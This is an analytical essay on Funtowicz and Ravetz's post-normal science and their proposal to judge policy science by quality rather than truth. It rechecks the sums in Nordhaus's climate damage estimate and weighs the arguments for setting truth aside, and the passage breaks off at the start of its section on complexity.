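# Quality rather than truth as the standard for policy-relevant science

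## What post-normal science proposes, and what it was reacting to

Post-normal science is an approach to using science in policy decisions where facts are uncertain, values are in dispute, stakes are high and time is short. Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz developed it in the 1980s and early 1990s, mainly with environmental and industrial risks in mind. Its most contested element is their claim that, in such cases, people should judge scientific information by its quality, meaning its fitness for its intended function, and stop expecting science to supply the truth.

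Funtowicz and Ravetz (1990), in *Uncertainty and Quality in Science for Policy*, partly blame the neglect of uncertainty on the prejudices that mathematical language is inherently precise and that scientific assertions are necessarily correct. Funtowicz had taught mathematics, logic and research methodology in Buenos Aires and was by then a visiting scientist at the European Community's Joint Research Centre in Italy. Ravetz had been Reader in the history and philosophy of science at Leeds. Kovacic and Biggeri (2023), in *Post-normal science 30 years on*, recount that the pair tried other names before "post-normal science", including "total environmental assessment" and "second-order science". *Science for the Post-Normal Age* (Funtowicz and Ravetz, 1993) popularized the name that lasted, and by January 2023 the article had some 6,000 citations on Google Scholar.

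### Normal science, and the picture of facts settling policy

The word "normal" comes from the historian Thomas Kuhn. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he used "normal science" to mean routine puzzle-solving within a paradigm, an exemplar of good work that a community of specialists does not question. The specialists share a training and, mostly without noticing it, standards for which problems are worth solving and which solutions are acceptable. They lose their unanimity only when the puzzle-solving fails badly enough to embarrass them, and a scientific revolution may then replace the old paradigm with a new one.

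Funtowicz and Ravetz gave their fullest account of Kuhn in "The Emergence of Post-Normal Science", a 1991 paper reprinted in von Schomberg's *Science, Politics and Morality* (1993). They were interested in the social side of his work. They pointed out that the foundations of physics are no more settled than those of psychology. Physicists can leave the matter alone because their puzzle-solving works and because they ignore colleagues who keep raising it. A closed group of specialists thus checks its own work, and everyone else takes the results on trust.

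Von Schomberg, in a separate chapter, describes science as a "functional authority", meaning that officials who cannot verify a finding themselves act as if it were true because they trust the system that produced it. That trust is usually reasonable, and it works as long as the experts know what would make a claim true. Two meteorologists may disagree about tomorrow's rain, but they agree on what evidence would bear on it, so evidence can settle their argument.

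Funtowicz and Ravetz associated successes like Louis Pasteur's against anthrax with a general picture of science in government, in which researchers establish the facts and the facts then determine the policy. In such successes, a scientist isolates a piece of nature, keeps it pure and stable in a laboratory, learns to control it there, and extends that control to the countryside. They did not belittle these successes, but they argued that the picture misleads when people apply it to different kinds of problems and expect that "true scientific facts simply determine the correct policy conclusions".

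### The four conditions

Post-normal science is meant for problems where "facts are uncertain, values in dispute, stakes high and decisions urgent". Its proponents gave the example of sea-level rise caused by a warming climate, which shows how each condition creates difficulties.

The facts are uncertain at every step from human emissions, through changes in the biosphere and the climate, to the height of the water at a particular harbour. Nobody can run the experiment, so researchers turn to computer models. Funtowicz and Ravetz thought these essentially untestable, because in many studies of industrial risk the inputs were guesses collected from experts, and modellers might have nothing to compare their results with except those of other untestable models.

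Values enter the research itself, as well as a government's choice of which districts to defend and which to give up. Any statistical test has to trade false alarms against missed detections. Funtowicz and Ravetz imagined an inspector looking for defective items in a large shipment. A bad apple spoils its barrel, but a bad landmine can destroy the neighbourhood, so how strict the inspector should be depends on how much harm the mistakes would do. In ordinary research, a convention settles the matter and no one thinks about it. In a dispute over pollution, it may be what the parties are fighting about, because one side wants the factory presumed safe and the other wants it presumed dangerous.

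High stakes matter because no empirical argument is logically conclusive, so a party whose interests are threatened can always find some point of method to attack. Lawyers and hostile experts then challenge work that would otherwise have been published in a journal without dispute. Urgency matters because rebuilding a port or moving a population takes so long that planning has to start well before the evidence is in. Waiting for all the facts, they wrote, "would be another form of imprudence". In a later short guide, Funtowicz adds the COVID-19 pandemic as a second case, in which governments had to decide on intrusive measures while the behaviour of new variants was still unclear.

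Funtowicz and Ravetz also drew the idea as a diagram with two axes, one for uncertainty in the system under study and one for what is at stake in the decision. Where both are low, "applied science" with its standard routines is enough. The middle zone is "professional consultancy", the skilled judgement of a surgeon or an engineer acting for a client. The outermost zone is post-normal science. A dam can pass through all three. Engineers need research on the site and judgement to balance flood control against irrigation and power, but calculating the optimal design does not settle the matter for people whose homes and religious monuments the lake will flood.

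The slogan joins four conditions with an "and", but in the diagram a high value on either axis is enough for a problem to count as post-normal. Funtowicz and Ravetz therefore discussed cosmology as a case near one edge of the diagram, with great uncertainty and almost nothing to decide. Cosmology is a poor case for giving up truth as a standard, since cosmologists can wait. Their argument is strongest where all four conditions hold and somebody has to act before anyone can find out who was right.

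### Quality as the organizing principle

The best-known wording of the proposal comes from an essay on economics, *The worth of a songbird*. In it, Funtowicz and Ravetz (1994) asked how anyone could put a value on an endangered species, and argued that economists would need a post-normal science to do it. Under this approach, they wrote, "science is no longer imagined as delivering truth", and quality becomes its new "organizing principle". They argued that this principle would let people manage uncertainties and ethical conflicts that more research could not remove.

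In the 1991 paper, Funtowicz and Ravetz took their definition of "quality" from the British Standards Institution, which defined the quality of any product as the characteristics that bear on its ability to satisfy an established use. The quality of information therefore depends on who will use it and for what, so a number cannot be called good on its own. For this reason, they wanted reviewers to examine a study's purpose as well as its process, its product and the people behind it.

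Funtowicz and Ravetz wrote that post-normal science is complementary to applied science and professional consultancy and "not a replacement for traditional forms of science". They did not contest the expertise of qualified scientists in their accepted fields, but they questioned the quality of that expertise when people took it into these new settings. They also thought a problem could move back towards the ordinary zones. When a hazard first comes to notice, the evidence is anecdotal and the argument looks like plain politics, but the argument stimulates research, and the research makes the problem more tractable. Their example was lead in petrol, a dispute that was settled in this way before the evidence on health was conclusive. However, in the 1991 paper they also wrote that normal science must "be superseded" in the fields concerned, so readers who take post-normal science for a rival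 to ordinary science have some basis for that view.

If quality depends on use, specialists cannot be the only judges of it. Funtowicz and Ravetz therefore called for an extended peer community, in which everyone with a stake in an issue helps judge the science used on it, whether or not they are scientists. Their strongest example came from a survey by Brian Wynne of Lancaster University among sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, whose land had received radioactive contamination. Official scientists had assumed that the contaminants would drain through thin moorland soil as fast as through lowland pasture. The farmers knew the ground and would not have made that assumption. Although they could not have criticised the measurements, they could judge the methods and interpretations built around them. With Lyme disease, too, local residents spotted the pattern in a set of vague symptoms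 before doctors had a name for it. Funtowicz and Ravetz insisted that they wanted wider participation because it would catch mistakes, not out of a general fondness for democracy. Both examples support them, but in both the outsiders were right about something the experts had missed, which makes it hard to leave truth out of the account.

### Truth, accuracy, certainty and quality

Much of the later argument depends on distinguishing four words that people often use interchangeably. A tide table helps to show the differences. Suppose the table predicts high water at 14:10, with a depth of 5.2 metres at the harbour entrance, but on the day the water peaks at 14:16 at 5.1 metres.

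Taken literally, the entry is false. A claim is true when it matches the facts, and at 14:10 the tide was still rising. The entry is nevertheless accurate, because accuracy is how close an estimate comes, and this one missed by six minutes and ten centimetres. Certainty is how sure anyone was entitled to be beforehand. A harbour master who has compared the table with the gauge for years may be close to certain that, storms aside, it will not be out by more than twenty centimetres. Quality depends on what the table is used for. It is very good for bringing in a ship that needs 4.5 metres, but an engineer who needs the water level to the nearest centimetre would call the same entry poor.

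Precision is also different from accuracy. Funtowicz and Ravetz illustrated the difference with target shooting. Shots that cluster tightly are precise, but they are accurate only if they land near the bull's-eye. Similarly, printing a tide table to the second would make it more precise but no more accurate. They also asked whether there is a target at all.

Funtowicz and Ravetz mainly wanted to distinguish quality from certainty. In one of their examples, a forecast that the earth will warm by between 0 and 10 °C over forty years is almost certainly true but close to useless, because the consequences across that range run from trivial to nearly catastrophic. In another, estimates of how much fuelwood each person burned in the Himalayas differed by a factor of almost a hundred, but the information was still good enough for the decision because, by their account, every serious study agreed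 that deforestation was a real and urgent problem.

The forecast example succeeds in showing that a claim can be true and useless. The fuelwood example shows less than it seems to. The figures were good enough because they all implied a rougher claim, that the forests were in trouble, and they would have helped nobody if that claim had been false. Similarly, the tide table's "high water at 14:10" is false, but the harbour master relies on "high water within ten minutes of 14:10", which is true. In cases like these, fitness for use seems to depend on the truth of a less precise claim.

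### Three readings of the proposal

What, then, did Funtowicz and Ravetz want to do with truth? Their texts support more than one answer.

On the strong reading, truth is not a standard for policy science at all. Reviewers should ask whether information serves its function, and falsity counts against it only if it interferes with that function. The sentence from the songbird essay is easy to read this way, and so is a remark in the 1991 paper that science, as it prospered after the war, was losing its role as "the unique bearer of the True and therefore the Good".

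On the moderate reading, truth remains the aim but cannot serve as the working test. The same paper also supports this reading, describing truth as "a regulative principle for our striving", an ideal that guides inquiry although no one can certify that they have reached it. Funtowicz and Ravetz put safety in the same class. Everyone wants a safe reactor, but no routine method can guarantee one, so inspectors check welds and procedures. By analogy, reviewers cannot yet check a forecast for 2100 against the outcome, so they should examine how the forecasters made it and how honestly they stated its uncertainties.

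On the weak reading, truth is needed but is not enough. Funtowicz writes that in these settings normal science is "still necessary, but no longer sufficient". He is describing a way of doing science, but the remark extends naturally to truth. A finding should be true, or near enough, and should also bear on the decision and arrive in time. Few scientists would disagree with that. Later defenders of post-normal science sound closer to the milder readings than to the strong one. Kovacic and Biggeri, for example, deny that it is "the science of post-truth".

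The readings differ on whether a forecast that is false but effective is acceptable. Suppose forecasters privately expect a flood of two metres but announce three, because they believe people will not leave their homes for less, and everyone gets out. On the strong reading, if the forecast's function was to get people out, there is nothing wrong with the forecast itself, though it may matter whether people will believe the next one. On the moderate reading, the forecasters have betrayed the aim of their work, but reviewers will discover this only if they check how the number was produced, because a dishonest number can look the same as an honest mistake. On the weak reading, the forecast is unacceptable however many people it saved.

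## How Funtowicz and Ravetz judge quality: the case of a climate damage estimate

In their 1993 article, Funtowicz and Ravetz set out what reviewers should look for. A year later, in the songbird essay, they applied their ideas to the economist William Nordhaus's published estimate that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would cost the United States 0.26% of its national income. The table behind the estimate is short enough for anyone to recompute, and some of Funtowicz and Ravetz's own sums turn out to be wrong.

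### Process, product, person and purpose

According to Funtowicz and Ravetz, the kind of work determines how much a study's process, product, person and purpose each matter, and who is fit to judge them. In "core" science, or curiosity-driven research, reviewers mainly assess the process by reading a report and judging whether the researchers did the work properly. Only specialists in the same subject can do this well, because they know how to infer what a report leaves unstated.

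In applied science the product matters too, and its users can judge it without following every step of the research. Users may care about things the researchers did not. For example, an average reading for a toxic substance may be good enough for general regulation, but it is a poor guide for someone exposed to brief, damaging peaks.

The individual matters more in professional work. Nobody expects two architects to draw the same building from the same brief, and a patient can ask for a second opinion without questioning the first doctor's competence. Clients therefore help judge the quality of the work, though they lack the technical training. Funtowicz and Ravetz add that the same academic may speak as a researcher, as an independent adviser or, if a funder controls the research closely enough, as something like the funder's employee, and the audience may not know which.

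In post-normal science the purposes of the research conflict, so they are reviewed too, and everyone with a stake can take part. Funtowicz and Ravetz saw this as the next step after applied science, where users had already joined the review. They admitted that some activists treat scientists as hired guns and want unhelpful data suppressed, and they asked whether such people belong in an extended peer community. They did not settle the question, but they observed that traditional science has always had members like that, and that a shared commitment to integrity has still kept up the quality of its work.

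### Three levels of uncertainty

Reviewers also have to ask what kind of uncertainty a number has. Funtowicz and Ravetz distinguish three levels, which they record beside the number in a notation called NUSAP. The technical level is inexactness, the scatter in measurements that standard statistics can handle. The methodological level is unreliability, where a method may be biased or a theory may not suit the case, and an expert has to judge how far to trust the result. The third level, the "border with ignorance", covers omissions the analysts are unaware of. Funtowicz and Ravetz compare it to doubting, in target shooting, whether there is a target at all.

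The distinction matters because the error bars scientists usually report cover only the first level. Funtowicz and Ravetz quote the statistician J. C. Bailar, who thought that in problems such as the human effect on global temperature, the other kinds of uncertainty swamp random variation. A narrow confidence interval may therefore reassure readers more than it should.

In the songbird essay, Funtowicz and Ravetz judge quality by how far the recommended policy is "robust against those underlying uncertainties". A reviewer can test this by varying the doubtful inputs across their plausible range and checking whether the advice changes. If the advice stays the same, the uncertainty doesn't affect that decision, but if it changes, no one can justifiably be more confident in the advice than in the inputs.

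### Nordhaus's estimate

William Nordhaus (1991), in *To Slow or Not to Slow*, wanted to weigh the cost of cutting greenhouse gas emissions against the damage the cuts would prevent. He warned that studies of the damage were "in their infancy" and that he could hope only for an order-of-magnitude estimate. He first sorted the sectors of the 1981 American economy by their sensitivity to climate. About 3% of output came from highly sensitive sectors such as farming, and another 10% from moderately sensitive ones. He expected warming to have almost no effect on the remaining 87%, which included manufacturing, finance and government. He then estimated the effect of 3 °C of warming on the sensitive sectors, drawing on a report by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and counting gains as positive and losses as negative.

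| Sector | Effect (billions of 1981 dollars) |
|---|---|
| Farms | −10.6 to +9.7 |
| Forestry, fisheries, other | small, + or − |
| Construction | + |
| Water transportation | ? |
| Electricity demand | −1.65 |
| Non-electric space heating | +1.16 |
| Water and sanitary services | −? |
| Land lost to the sea | −1.55 |
| Protection of sheltered coasts | −0.90 |
| Protection of open coasts | −2.84 |
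| Hotels, lodging, recreation | ? |
| **Total (central estimate)** | **−6.23** |
| **Share of national income** | **−0.26%** |

Five of the eleven entries have no number. The table also omits human health, biological diversity and everything else that national accounts do not measure. To allow for the gaps, Nordhaus suggested raising the loss from about 0.25% to 1%, an adjustment he called "purely ad hoc". His "hunch" was that the true figure was unlikely to exceed 2%.

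### The charges

Funtowicz and Ravetz picked this paper because it was more careful about uncertainty than most. They found all three levels of uncertainty in it. Nordhaus gave ranges for many of his figures, described the reliability of his higher estimates with the words "informed hunch", and closed with a list of important oversimplifications. They objected that he ignored these caveats in his calculations.

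Funtowicz and Ravetz first criticised the estimate for false precision. One entry in the table is uncertain by 20 billion dollars, while neighbouring entries are given to the nearest 10 million. They compared this to an old joke about a museum attendant who tells visitors that some dinosaur bones are 56,000,012 years old, because they were 56,000,000 years old when he started the job twelve years earlier. They called −0.26% a "magic number", one that makes a mass of guesswork seem to contain a hard core of fact. They also said that Nordhaus had added up wrongly and that the total should be −8.55. Allowing for the range in the farm estimate, they put the result anywhere from −0.44% to +0.4%, which would make a benefit as likely as a loss.

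The step from 0.26% to 1% or 2% dwarfs everything in the table, and they also complained that Nordhaus never explained why his hunch stopped there rather than at 10%. *The environmental economics echo chamber* (2019), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, criticizes Nordhaus for still making a "judgmental adjustment of 25%" for unquantified sectors in his 2016 work.

The second charge was that Nordhaus had introduced value judgments without acknowledging them. He went from saying that his approach might "help clarify the questions" to saying that a sensible strategy needs a careful weighing of costs and damages. Funtowicz and Ravetz thought this put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to spend money on preventing climate change. They also saw his values in what they took to be a recommendation of "climatic engineering", such as shooting particles into the stratosphere.

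### Checking the sums

Nordhaus's addition is correct. Electricity and heating together come to −0.49 and the three coastal entries to −5.29, so the five precise figures total −5.78. Adding the midpoint of the farm range, −0.45, gives −6.23, a loss of 0.26% of the national income of 2,415.1 billion dollars. The only evident way to reach −8.55 is to count the heating entry of 1.16 as a loss. It is a gain, because people in a warmer country burn less fuel in winter. Funtowicz and Ravetz describe all five figures as lying around −1 or −2, so they seem to have overlooked the heating entry's positive sign.

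Their interval is also wrong. The two ends of the farm entry equal −0.44% and +0.40% of national income, so they had converted only that entry and left out the other five. With those included, the range is −16.38 to +3.92 billion dollars, or −0.68% to +0.16%. It is as wide as theirs, but about four-fifths of it is loss, so it no longer supports calling a benefit "equally likely". They also accused Nordhaus of tactfully ignoring the chance of a benefit, although he had written earlier in his paper that the greenhouse effect "might on balance actually be economically advantageous".

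A third error weakened their own case. They said that for the loss to reach 2%, the unquantified items would have to be around three times as large as the quantified ones. That ratio is about right for a 1% loss. A 2% loss would require some 42 billion dollars of unquantified items, nearly seven times the total in the table, so Nordhaus was relying on his hunch even more than they said.

None of this justifies the 0.26%. The farm range spans 20.3 billion dollars, more than three times the size of the −6.23 billion total, so the decimals in both −6.23 and −8.55 are meaningless. Funtowicz and Ravetz recommended a "ballpark arithmetic" in which large uncertainties make small numbers negligible, and by that standard their own error of 2.32 billion hardly matters.

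The precise entries are also less certain than they look. Nordhaus put the land lost to the sea at about 4,000 square miles. In *Assessing Climate Change Risks* (1993), a review, the Berkeley economists Fisher and Hanemann point out that the EPA had given a range of 2,180 to 6,147 square miles for the same 50-centimetre rise. If the cost is proportional to the area, the entry of −1.55 could range from about −0.8 to −2.4.

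### Behind the farm entry

The farm entry has a problem that adding up the table would not reveal. It comes from a study that fed the results of two climate models, one from NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies and one from the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory at Princeton, into models of crops and farm markets. The final version of *The Potential Effects of Global Climate Change on the United States* (US Environmental Protection Agency, 1989) gives a gain of 10.6 billion dollars under the Goddard model and a loss of 9.7 billion under the Princeton one. Nordhaus has the signs reversed, with a loss of 10.6 billion and a gain of 9.7 billion.

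Nordhaus cited the 1988 draft, so the signs may have changed between the two versions, but he more likely switched them by accident. With the final report's signs, the midpoint becomes +0.45, the total −5.33 and the share of national income 0.22%, a trivial difference. Funtowicz and Ravetz reprinted the range with Nordhaus's signs. Fisher and Hanemann did too, although they gave the EPA's figures with the correct signs later in the same paper.

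The choice of a midpoint matters more. One climate model implied a gain of about 10 billion dollars and the other a loss of about 10 billion, so neither result was close to the midpoint of −0.45. Averaging them made it look as if farmers would be little affected, when the models disagreed about whether farmers would gain or lose.

A midpoint can mislead a decision-maker even when it sums up the evidence fairly. Titus (1992), in *The Costs of Climate Change to the United States*, shows this with a hypothetical farm. The farm's most likely loss is 9 acre-feet of water, which would cost 27 dollars. But much larger losses are possible, and the cost rises faster than the amount of water lost, so the average cost over all possible losses is 105 dollars. People who dislike risk would pay about 200 dollars to avoid it.

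Both of the farm figures that Nordhaus used also assume that extra carbon dioxide makes crops grow better. The EPA warned that it might have overestimated this effect, partly because crops in windy, pest-ridden fields may respond less than crops in a laboratory, and partly because the study assumed more carbon dioxide in 2060 than current trends implied. It therefore published results without the effect, which were losses of 5.9 and 33.6 billion dollars. Putting those into Nordhaus's table gives a total loss of about 0.5% or 1.6% of national income. The farm figures are in 1982 dollars, but this makes little difference. Leaving the effect out is an extreme assumption, since plants do respond to carbon dioxide. But the higher total is most of the way to Nordhaus's 2% ceiling, and it still excludes the items that his table marks with a question mark.

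Of the three levels, the gap between the two climate models and the doubt about crop growth belong to unreliability, and the unquantified sectors lie at the border with ignorance. Titus's own estimate shows how much these levels can matter. Titus, who worked at the EPA, relied mostly on the same two climate models and used the agency's studies of farming, electricity and sea level. He put the cost of a doubling at 37 to 351 billion dollars a year, most likely between 92 and 130 billion. His figures are not directly comparable with Nordhaus's, because he assumed a larger future economy and left out the savings on heating. He also included deaths from heat, water shortages and polluted air, and he assumed that society would pay to offset damage to the environment.

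### Does the advice survive?

Nordhaus had run something close to the robustness test on his own policy. He calculated the "efficient" cut in emissions for three levels of damage. The efficient cut is the point at which preventing one more ton of emissions would cost as much as the damage that ton would do.

| Damage (share of output) | Discount rate minus growth rate | Damage per ton of carbon | Efficient cut in emissions |
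|---|---|---|---|
| ¼% | 1% | $1.83 | very little |
| 1% | 1% | $7.33 | 11% |
| 2% | 0 | $66 | about one-third |

The recommended cut ranges from almost nothing to a third, so it is plainly not robust to the uncertainty. Funtowicz and Ravetz were right that the policy is sensitive to the damage figure. They said that a loss of 10% would call for a very different emphasis. On Nordhaus's own cost figures, with the middle discount rate, a loss of that size would justify a cut of roughly 35%.

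Some of his advice depends less on the damage figure. In both the middle and the high case, he found that cutting chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerant and aerosol gases that also damage the ozone layer, was worth the cost, and that planting trees would contribute little. The two cases differed on carbon dioxide. A government could have acted on his finding about CFCs without knowing which damage figure was right, unless it believed the lowest one.

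It is therefore hard to accept that Nordhaus made his recommendations look far more certain than his evidence allowed. He reported all three cuts and called his estimates "highly tentative". Funtowicz and Ravetz quote his conclusion that there was no strong presumption of substantial damage, and his call for a careful weighing of costs and damages. They omit a sentence between the two, in which Nordhaus wrote that the conclusion was no argument for "a laissez-faire attitude to the greenhouse effect".

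Their evidence of hidden values is also weak in places. Nordhaus's paper lists climatic engineering among possible responses, but he said that careful analysis of it was only beginning, and he studied emission cuts instead. He did write that people had already identified "cost-effective" schemes, which a critic could fairly call premature.

Nordhaus's choice of discount rate involved a value judgment with a much larger effect, and he made it openly. In the bottom row of the table, he doubled the damage used in the middle row and also stopped discounting future losses relative to growth. Doubling the damage alone would have raised the efficient cut from 11% to about 14%, based on his cost figures. Nearly all the rest of the rise, to a third, comes from the discount rate, which depends partly on how much weight people today should give to people in the future. Nordhaus called the choice "a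 thorny issue" and showed results for several rates.

The point about the burden of proof is stronger. Nordhaus wrote that he knew of no studies pointing to major costs in health, biological diversity and the other areas outside the national accounts, and he concluded that there was no strong presumption of substantial damage. But hardly anyone had measured those costs. In their 1993 article, Funtowicz and Ravetz asked whether people treat a lack of evidence of harm as evidence of no harm. Nordhaus's conclusion comes close to doing so. Someone who started from the opposite presumption could have read the same table as a reason to worry.

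### Judging without the technical detail

Funtowicz and Ravetz concluded from the exercise that people can judge the quality of technical arguments "independently of a technical analysis of the subject-matter", which is only partly right. Anyone who can read a table can see that giving a total to the nearest 10 million dollars makes no sense when there is a range of 20 billion. That criticism is sound, and so is the one about the hunch. But a reader needs the EPA's report to learn that the farm range left out the agency's worst results, and some knowledge of crops to decide how much that matters. Funtowicz and Ravetz accepted the range as given, so they missed a good part of the uncertainty in the table's most uncertain line.

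Funtowicz and Ravetz also got the sign of the heating entry wrong, and judgments of quality can contain such errors. A reviewer who says that an author has added up wrongly is making a claim about the sum, and that claim may be false. This bears on whether we can judge quality without relying on truth.

Later work in the same tradition gives specialists a role again. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues, including Funtowicz, 2012) proposes "sensitivity auditing", a set of seven rules for checking models that governments use. The rules include looking for hidden assumptions and not reporting results with more digits than the uncertainty allows.

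One of their examples is a Dutch estimate that overhead power lines cause 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases of childhood leukaemia a year, out of about 110 nationwide. Reviewers found 35 assumptions behind the estimate and went through them at a workshop with experts from the institute that had produced it. The assumptions that mattered most to the result had the weakest support. The main one was that power lines cause leukaemia at all, which the ministry had told the institute to assume. Participants traced the most doubtful assumptions to numbers the institute had taken from other disciplines before starting its own calculation, much as Nordhaus had taken the farm figures from the EPA.

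## The arguments for setting truth aside, and the objections to them

The experts at the Dutch workshop could say which assumptions behind the leukaemia estimate were weak without knowing whether power lines cause leukaemia. Funtowicz and Ravetz thought that people who review science for policy are often in this position. Their writings contain at least five separate arguments for setting truth aside, although they never collected them in one place. Most of these arguments have true premises, but they usually support a milder conclusion than the strong reading, on which truth is no standard for policy science at all.

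### Science as craft work

Ravetz was writing about quality long before post-normal science had a name. In *Scientific Knowledge and Its Social Problems* (1971), he described research as a craft. Chemists learn from working beside other chemists how to tell when a reading looks wrong or an instrument needs attention, and no manual covers all of this. Researchers differ in skill and all make mistakes, so a field stays sound only if its members catch each other's bad work.

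Ravetz feared that this control was failing. He thought that political and commercial interests had displaced research done from curiosity, and that many scientists now wrote shoddy papers mainly to raise their standing and win the next grant. Karpińska (2021), a sociologist at the University of Białystok, recounts these views in *Wiedza, władza, niepewność* ("Knowledge, power, uncertainty").

In a 1973 review, James Moor took the book to mean that philosophies which treat science as the pursuit of truth are obsolete. The craft account does not need so strong a conclusion. A chemist's craft skill matters because it keeps false results out of the journals. Ravetz wrote in 2012, in a passage Karpińska quotes, that objective knowledge depends on the subjective commitments of researchers. He called this a paradox, which it would hardly be if he had given up on objective knowledge.

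### Models that nobody can test

According to the argument from untestable models, reviewers should not judge long-range forecasts by their truth. Its premises are that nobody can check such a forecast against the outcome before someone has to act on it, and that a standard is useless to reviewers if they cannot apply it.

The objection is that this confuses truth with certainty. The number of herring in the North Sea at midnight on 1 January 1900 was either odd or even, though nobody will ever know which. In the same way, a forecast that the sea will rise by 60 to 80 centimetres by 2100 will prove right or wrong, whatever anyone can establish today. Being unable to test a model limits what people may claim to know from it, but does not show that there is nothing to know.

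Funtowicz and Ravetz could accept all this and reply that a reviewer still has no evidence for judging whether the work is true. The argument does support this moderate reading, in which truth is the aim of the work but cannot be the test of it. However, reviewers often have more evidence than the word "untestable" implies.

Ravetz's own history of the idea contains an example. Ravetz (2006), in *Post-Normal Science and the complexity of transitions towards sustainability*, recalls that post-normal science grew out of criticism of risk assessments for nuclear power stations. Analysts would put the chance of a serious accident at one in a million, and supporters of the plant would call it scientifically proven to be safe. Then, in 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had a serious accident within months of starting up. (Ravetz writes that it exploded, but in fact part of the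 core melted.)

Suppose an observer had been 99% sure that the risk was one in a million and 1% sure that it was one in a thousand. An accident is a thousand times more likely if the higher figure is right, so a single accident would have moved the odds from 99 to 1 in favour of the lower figure to about 10 to 1 against it. No one could have tested the original number in a laboratory, yet one event gave strong evidence that it was false. Ravetz concluded, probably rightly, that the uncertainties had overwhelmed the analysts' methods, but his evidence for this is that their answer was badly wrong.

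In a later interview, *Democratizing Science in an Age of Uncertainty*, Ravetz (2016) discussed why it was time to retire the doctrine of scientific certainty. The target of this argument is better described as that doctrine than as truth.

### Accepted facts that proved false

Ravetz gives another reason in a text for a workshop at InSIS, an Oxford institute that studies science and innovation. He thinks the traditional focus on truth is "very problematic philosophically" because science advances partly by showing that accepted facts are false. Spelled out, the argument is that today's accepted facts have the same kind of backing as the many that turned out false, so reviewers cannot treat acceptance by scientists as a sign of truth and need some other standard.

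Funtowicz and Ravetz point out that even the accepted values of physical constants change over time, and that a new value often lies outside the error bar of the old one. They also write of "yo-yo risks", such as dioxin, which experts rate as alarming in one period and less so in the next. When pellagra was common in the southern United States, many doctors believed it was an infection. Ravetz recalls that Joseph Goldberger met bitter opposition when he showed that it came from a poor diet.

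But saying that the doctors who believed pellagra was an infection were wrong means saying that it is not an infection, which relies on the standard of truth that the argument tells reviewers to drop. Without that standard, a critic could report only that the infection theory fell out of use. A defender may answer that he is using the standard only to show how often people who claim to meet it fail. That is a fair way to argue, but it leads to modesty about what anyone has established, and a doctor can be modest in this way and still care what causes pellagra.

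In 1941 the physicist Raymond Birge gave the speed of light as 299,776 kilometres per second, plus or minus 4. The modern value is about 299,792, so he was off by four times his stated margin of error. Birge was too certain, but his figure was accurate to within 0.006%. Critics who cite this episode against physicists need to specify whether they object to the physicists' confidence or to their results.

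Ravetz's list of past scientific dogmas is also uneven. In the InSIS text he puts "germ-caused disease" beside eugenics, but germs do cause many diseases, so the error can only have been to expect a germ behind diseases like pellagra as well. Separating what was sound in an old belief from what was not requires asking which part is true. Like the argument from untestable models, the argument from past dogmas supports the moderate reading. It gives reviewers a good reason never to certify a finding as beyond correction, but not to stop caring whether it is correct.

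### True facts do not settle policy

Policy depends on values as well as facts, so even a complete set of facts cannot determine what a government ought to do. Funtowicz and Ravetz conclude that science's contribution to such decisions cannot be to deliver truth.

The premises are right, but they show only that truth is not enough. Suppose engineers and ecologists know everything about a proposed dam, including that it will supply 50,000 homes with power and wipe out a species of songbird. Funtowicz and Ravetz are surely correct that no simple rule weighs the claims of the people against those of the species. But if the ecologists were instead mistaken, and the bird also bred well in the next valley, nobody would have to choose between the power and the species.

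Critics add that the argument attacks a position few scientists hold. In *Public engagement with 'post-normal science'*, Nerlich (2021) examined 231 readers' comments on a *Guardian* article about post-normal science and vaccines. Many readers objected to the idea that scientists ordinarily tell the public what to do. One compared scientists to a meteorologist who says it is raining and leaves you to decide what to wear. Nerlich agrees, and thinks the caricature appears in much of the writing on post-normal science.

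Newspaper comments are weak evidence of how scientists behave, and the caricature has sometimes been accurate. In the nuclear debates that Ravetz describes, people did treat a probability as enough to call a plant safe, as though no one had to decide how much risk was acceptable. The criticism does show that the argument works against a naive view of science advice, but someone who already distinguishes advice from decisions can accept all its premises without changing anything.

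A stronger reply is that facts and values cannot be separated so neatly in post-normal cases. Kovacic and Funtowicz, in *Post-Normal Science*, give the example of radioactive waste at Sellafield in north-west England, where technical doubts, public mistrust and disputes over fairness were so entangled that expert analysis could not resolve the matter. For disputes like this, Ravetz says the parties should treat the science they bring as evidence rather than hard fact. Each side can then question how certain or relevant it is, and negotiate. This is sensible advice, but evidence is always evidence that something is true, and evidence of a leak is useful only to negotiators who care whether the waste is leaking. The argument therefore supports the weak reading, on which science for policy needs truth and much else.

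### What talk of truth hides

The fourth argument is that scientists should talk about quality because presenting a finding as the truth does harm when a policy rests on it. Doing so encourages others to overlook the choices behind the finding and makes it harder for scientists to admit mistakes. In a 2003 encyclopaedia entry, which Karpińska quotes, Funtowicz and Ravetz called the goal of truth a distraction from the real tasks.

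Ravetz traces the second habit to education. According to his InSIS text, students learn from textbooks and examiners that every question has a right answer and that "in science there is no right to be wrong". Their training does not prepare them for the confusion they find when they begin research, or for hearing colleagues say in private that a rival's published work is poor. After one of his lectures on post-normal science, a young researcher told him, "Until tonight I thought that I was crazy."

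These are faults in how people talk about truth, and candour would correct them. Funtowicz and Ravetz themselves ask economists to say openly where they have placed the burden of proof and which precautionary principle they have adopted. An economist could do both and still claim that her findings were true. In *No funeral bells* (2017), Sheila Jasanoff and Hilton Simmet agree that the facts used in policy carry values, but they draw the opposite conclusion about truth. They want to "restore truth to its rightful place in democracy" by making governments explain who produced those facts, in response to whose concerns, and with what chance for others to deliberate.

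A defender of Funtowicz and Ravetz might say that calls for candour achieve little while training and careers reward the appearance of certainty, and that a new vocabulary could do more. That may be right, but it is a prediction about how scientists would behave, and one researcher's relief after a lecture is weak evidence for it. The new vocabulary can also hide things, since "fit for purpose" leaves out whose purpose it is.

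Another objection is that admitting an error means admitting that something one said was not so. Scientists who had really given up on truth could apologise for an unhelpful report, but they could not say that they had been mistaken. At most, then, the argument supports a rule that nobody should use the word "true" to end a discussion, and the moderate reading already includes that rule.

### Several legitimate perspectives

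Funtowicz and Ravetz's later writing relies more on complexity. Kovacic and Funtowicz call a problem complex when it has several representations that are not equivalent and cannot be reduced to one another. In the InSIS text, Ravetz describes a complex system as one with "no privileged perspective". The argument is that if policy problems are complex in this sense, there is no single truth about them for science to deliver.

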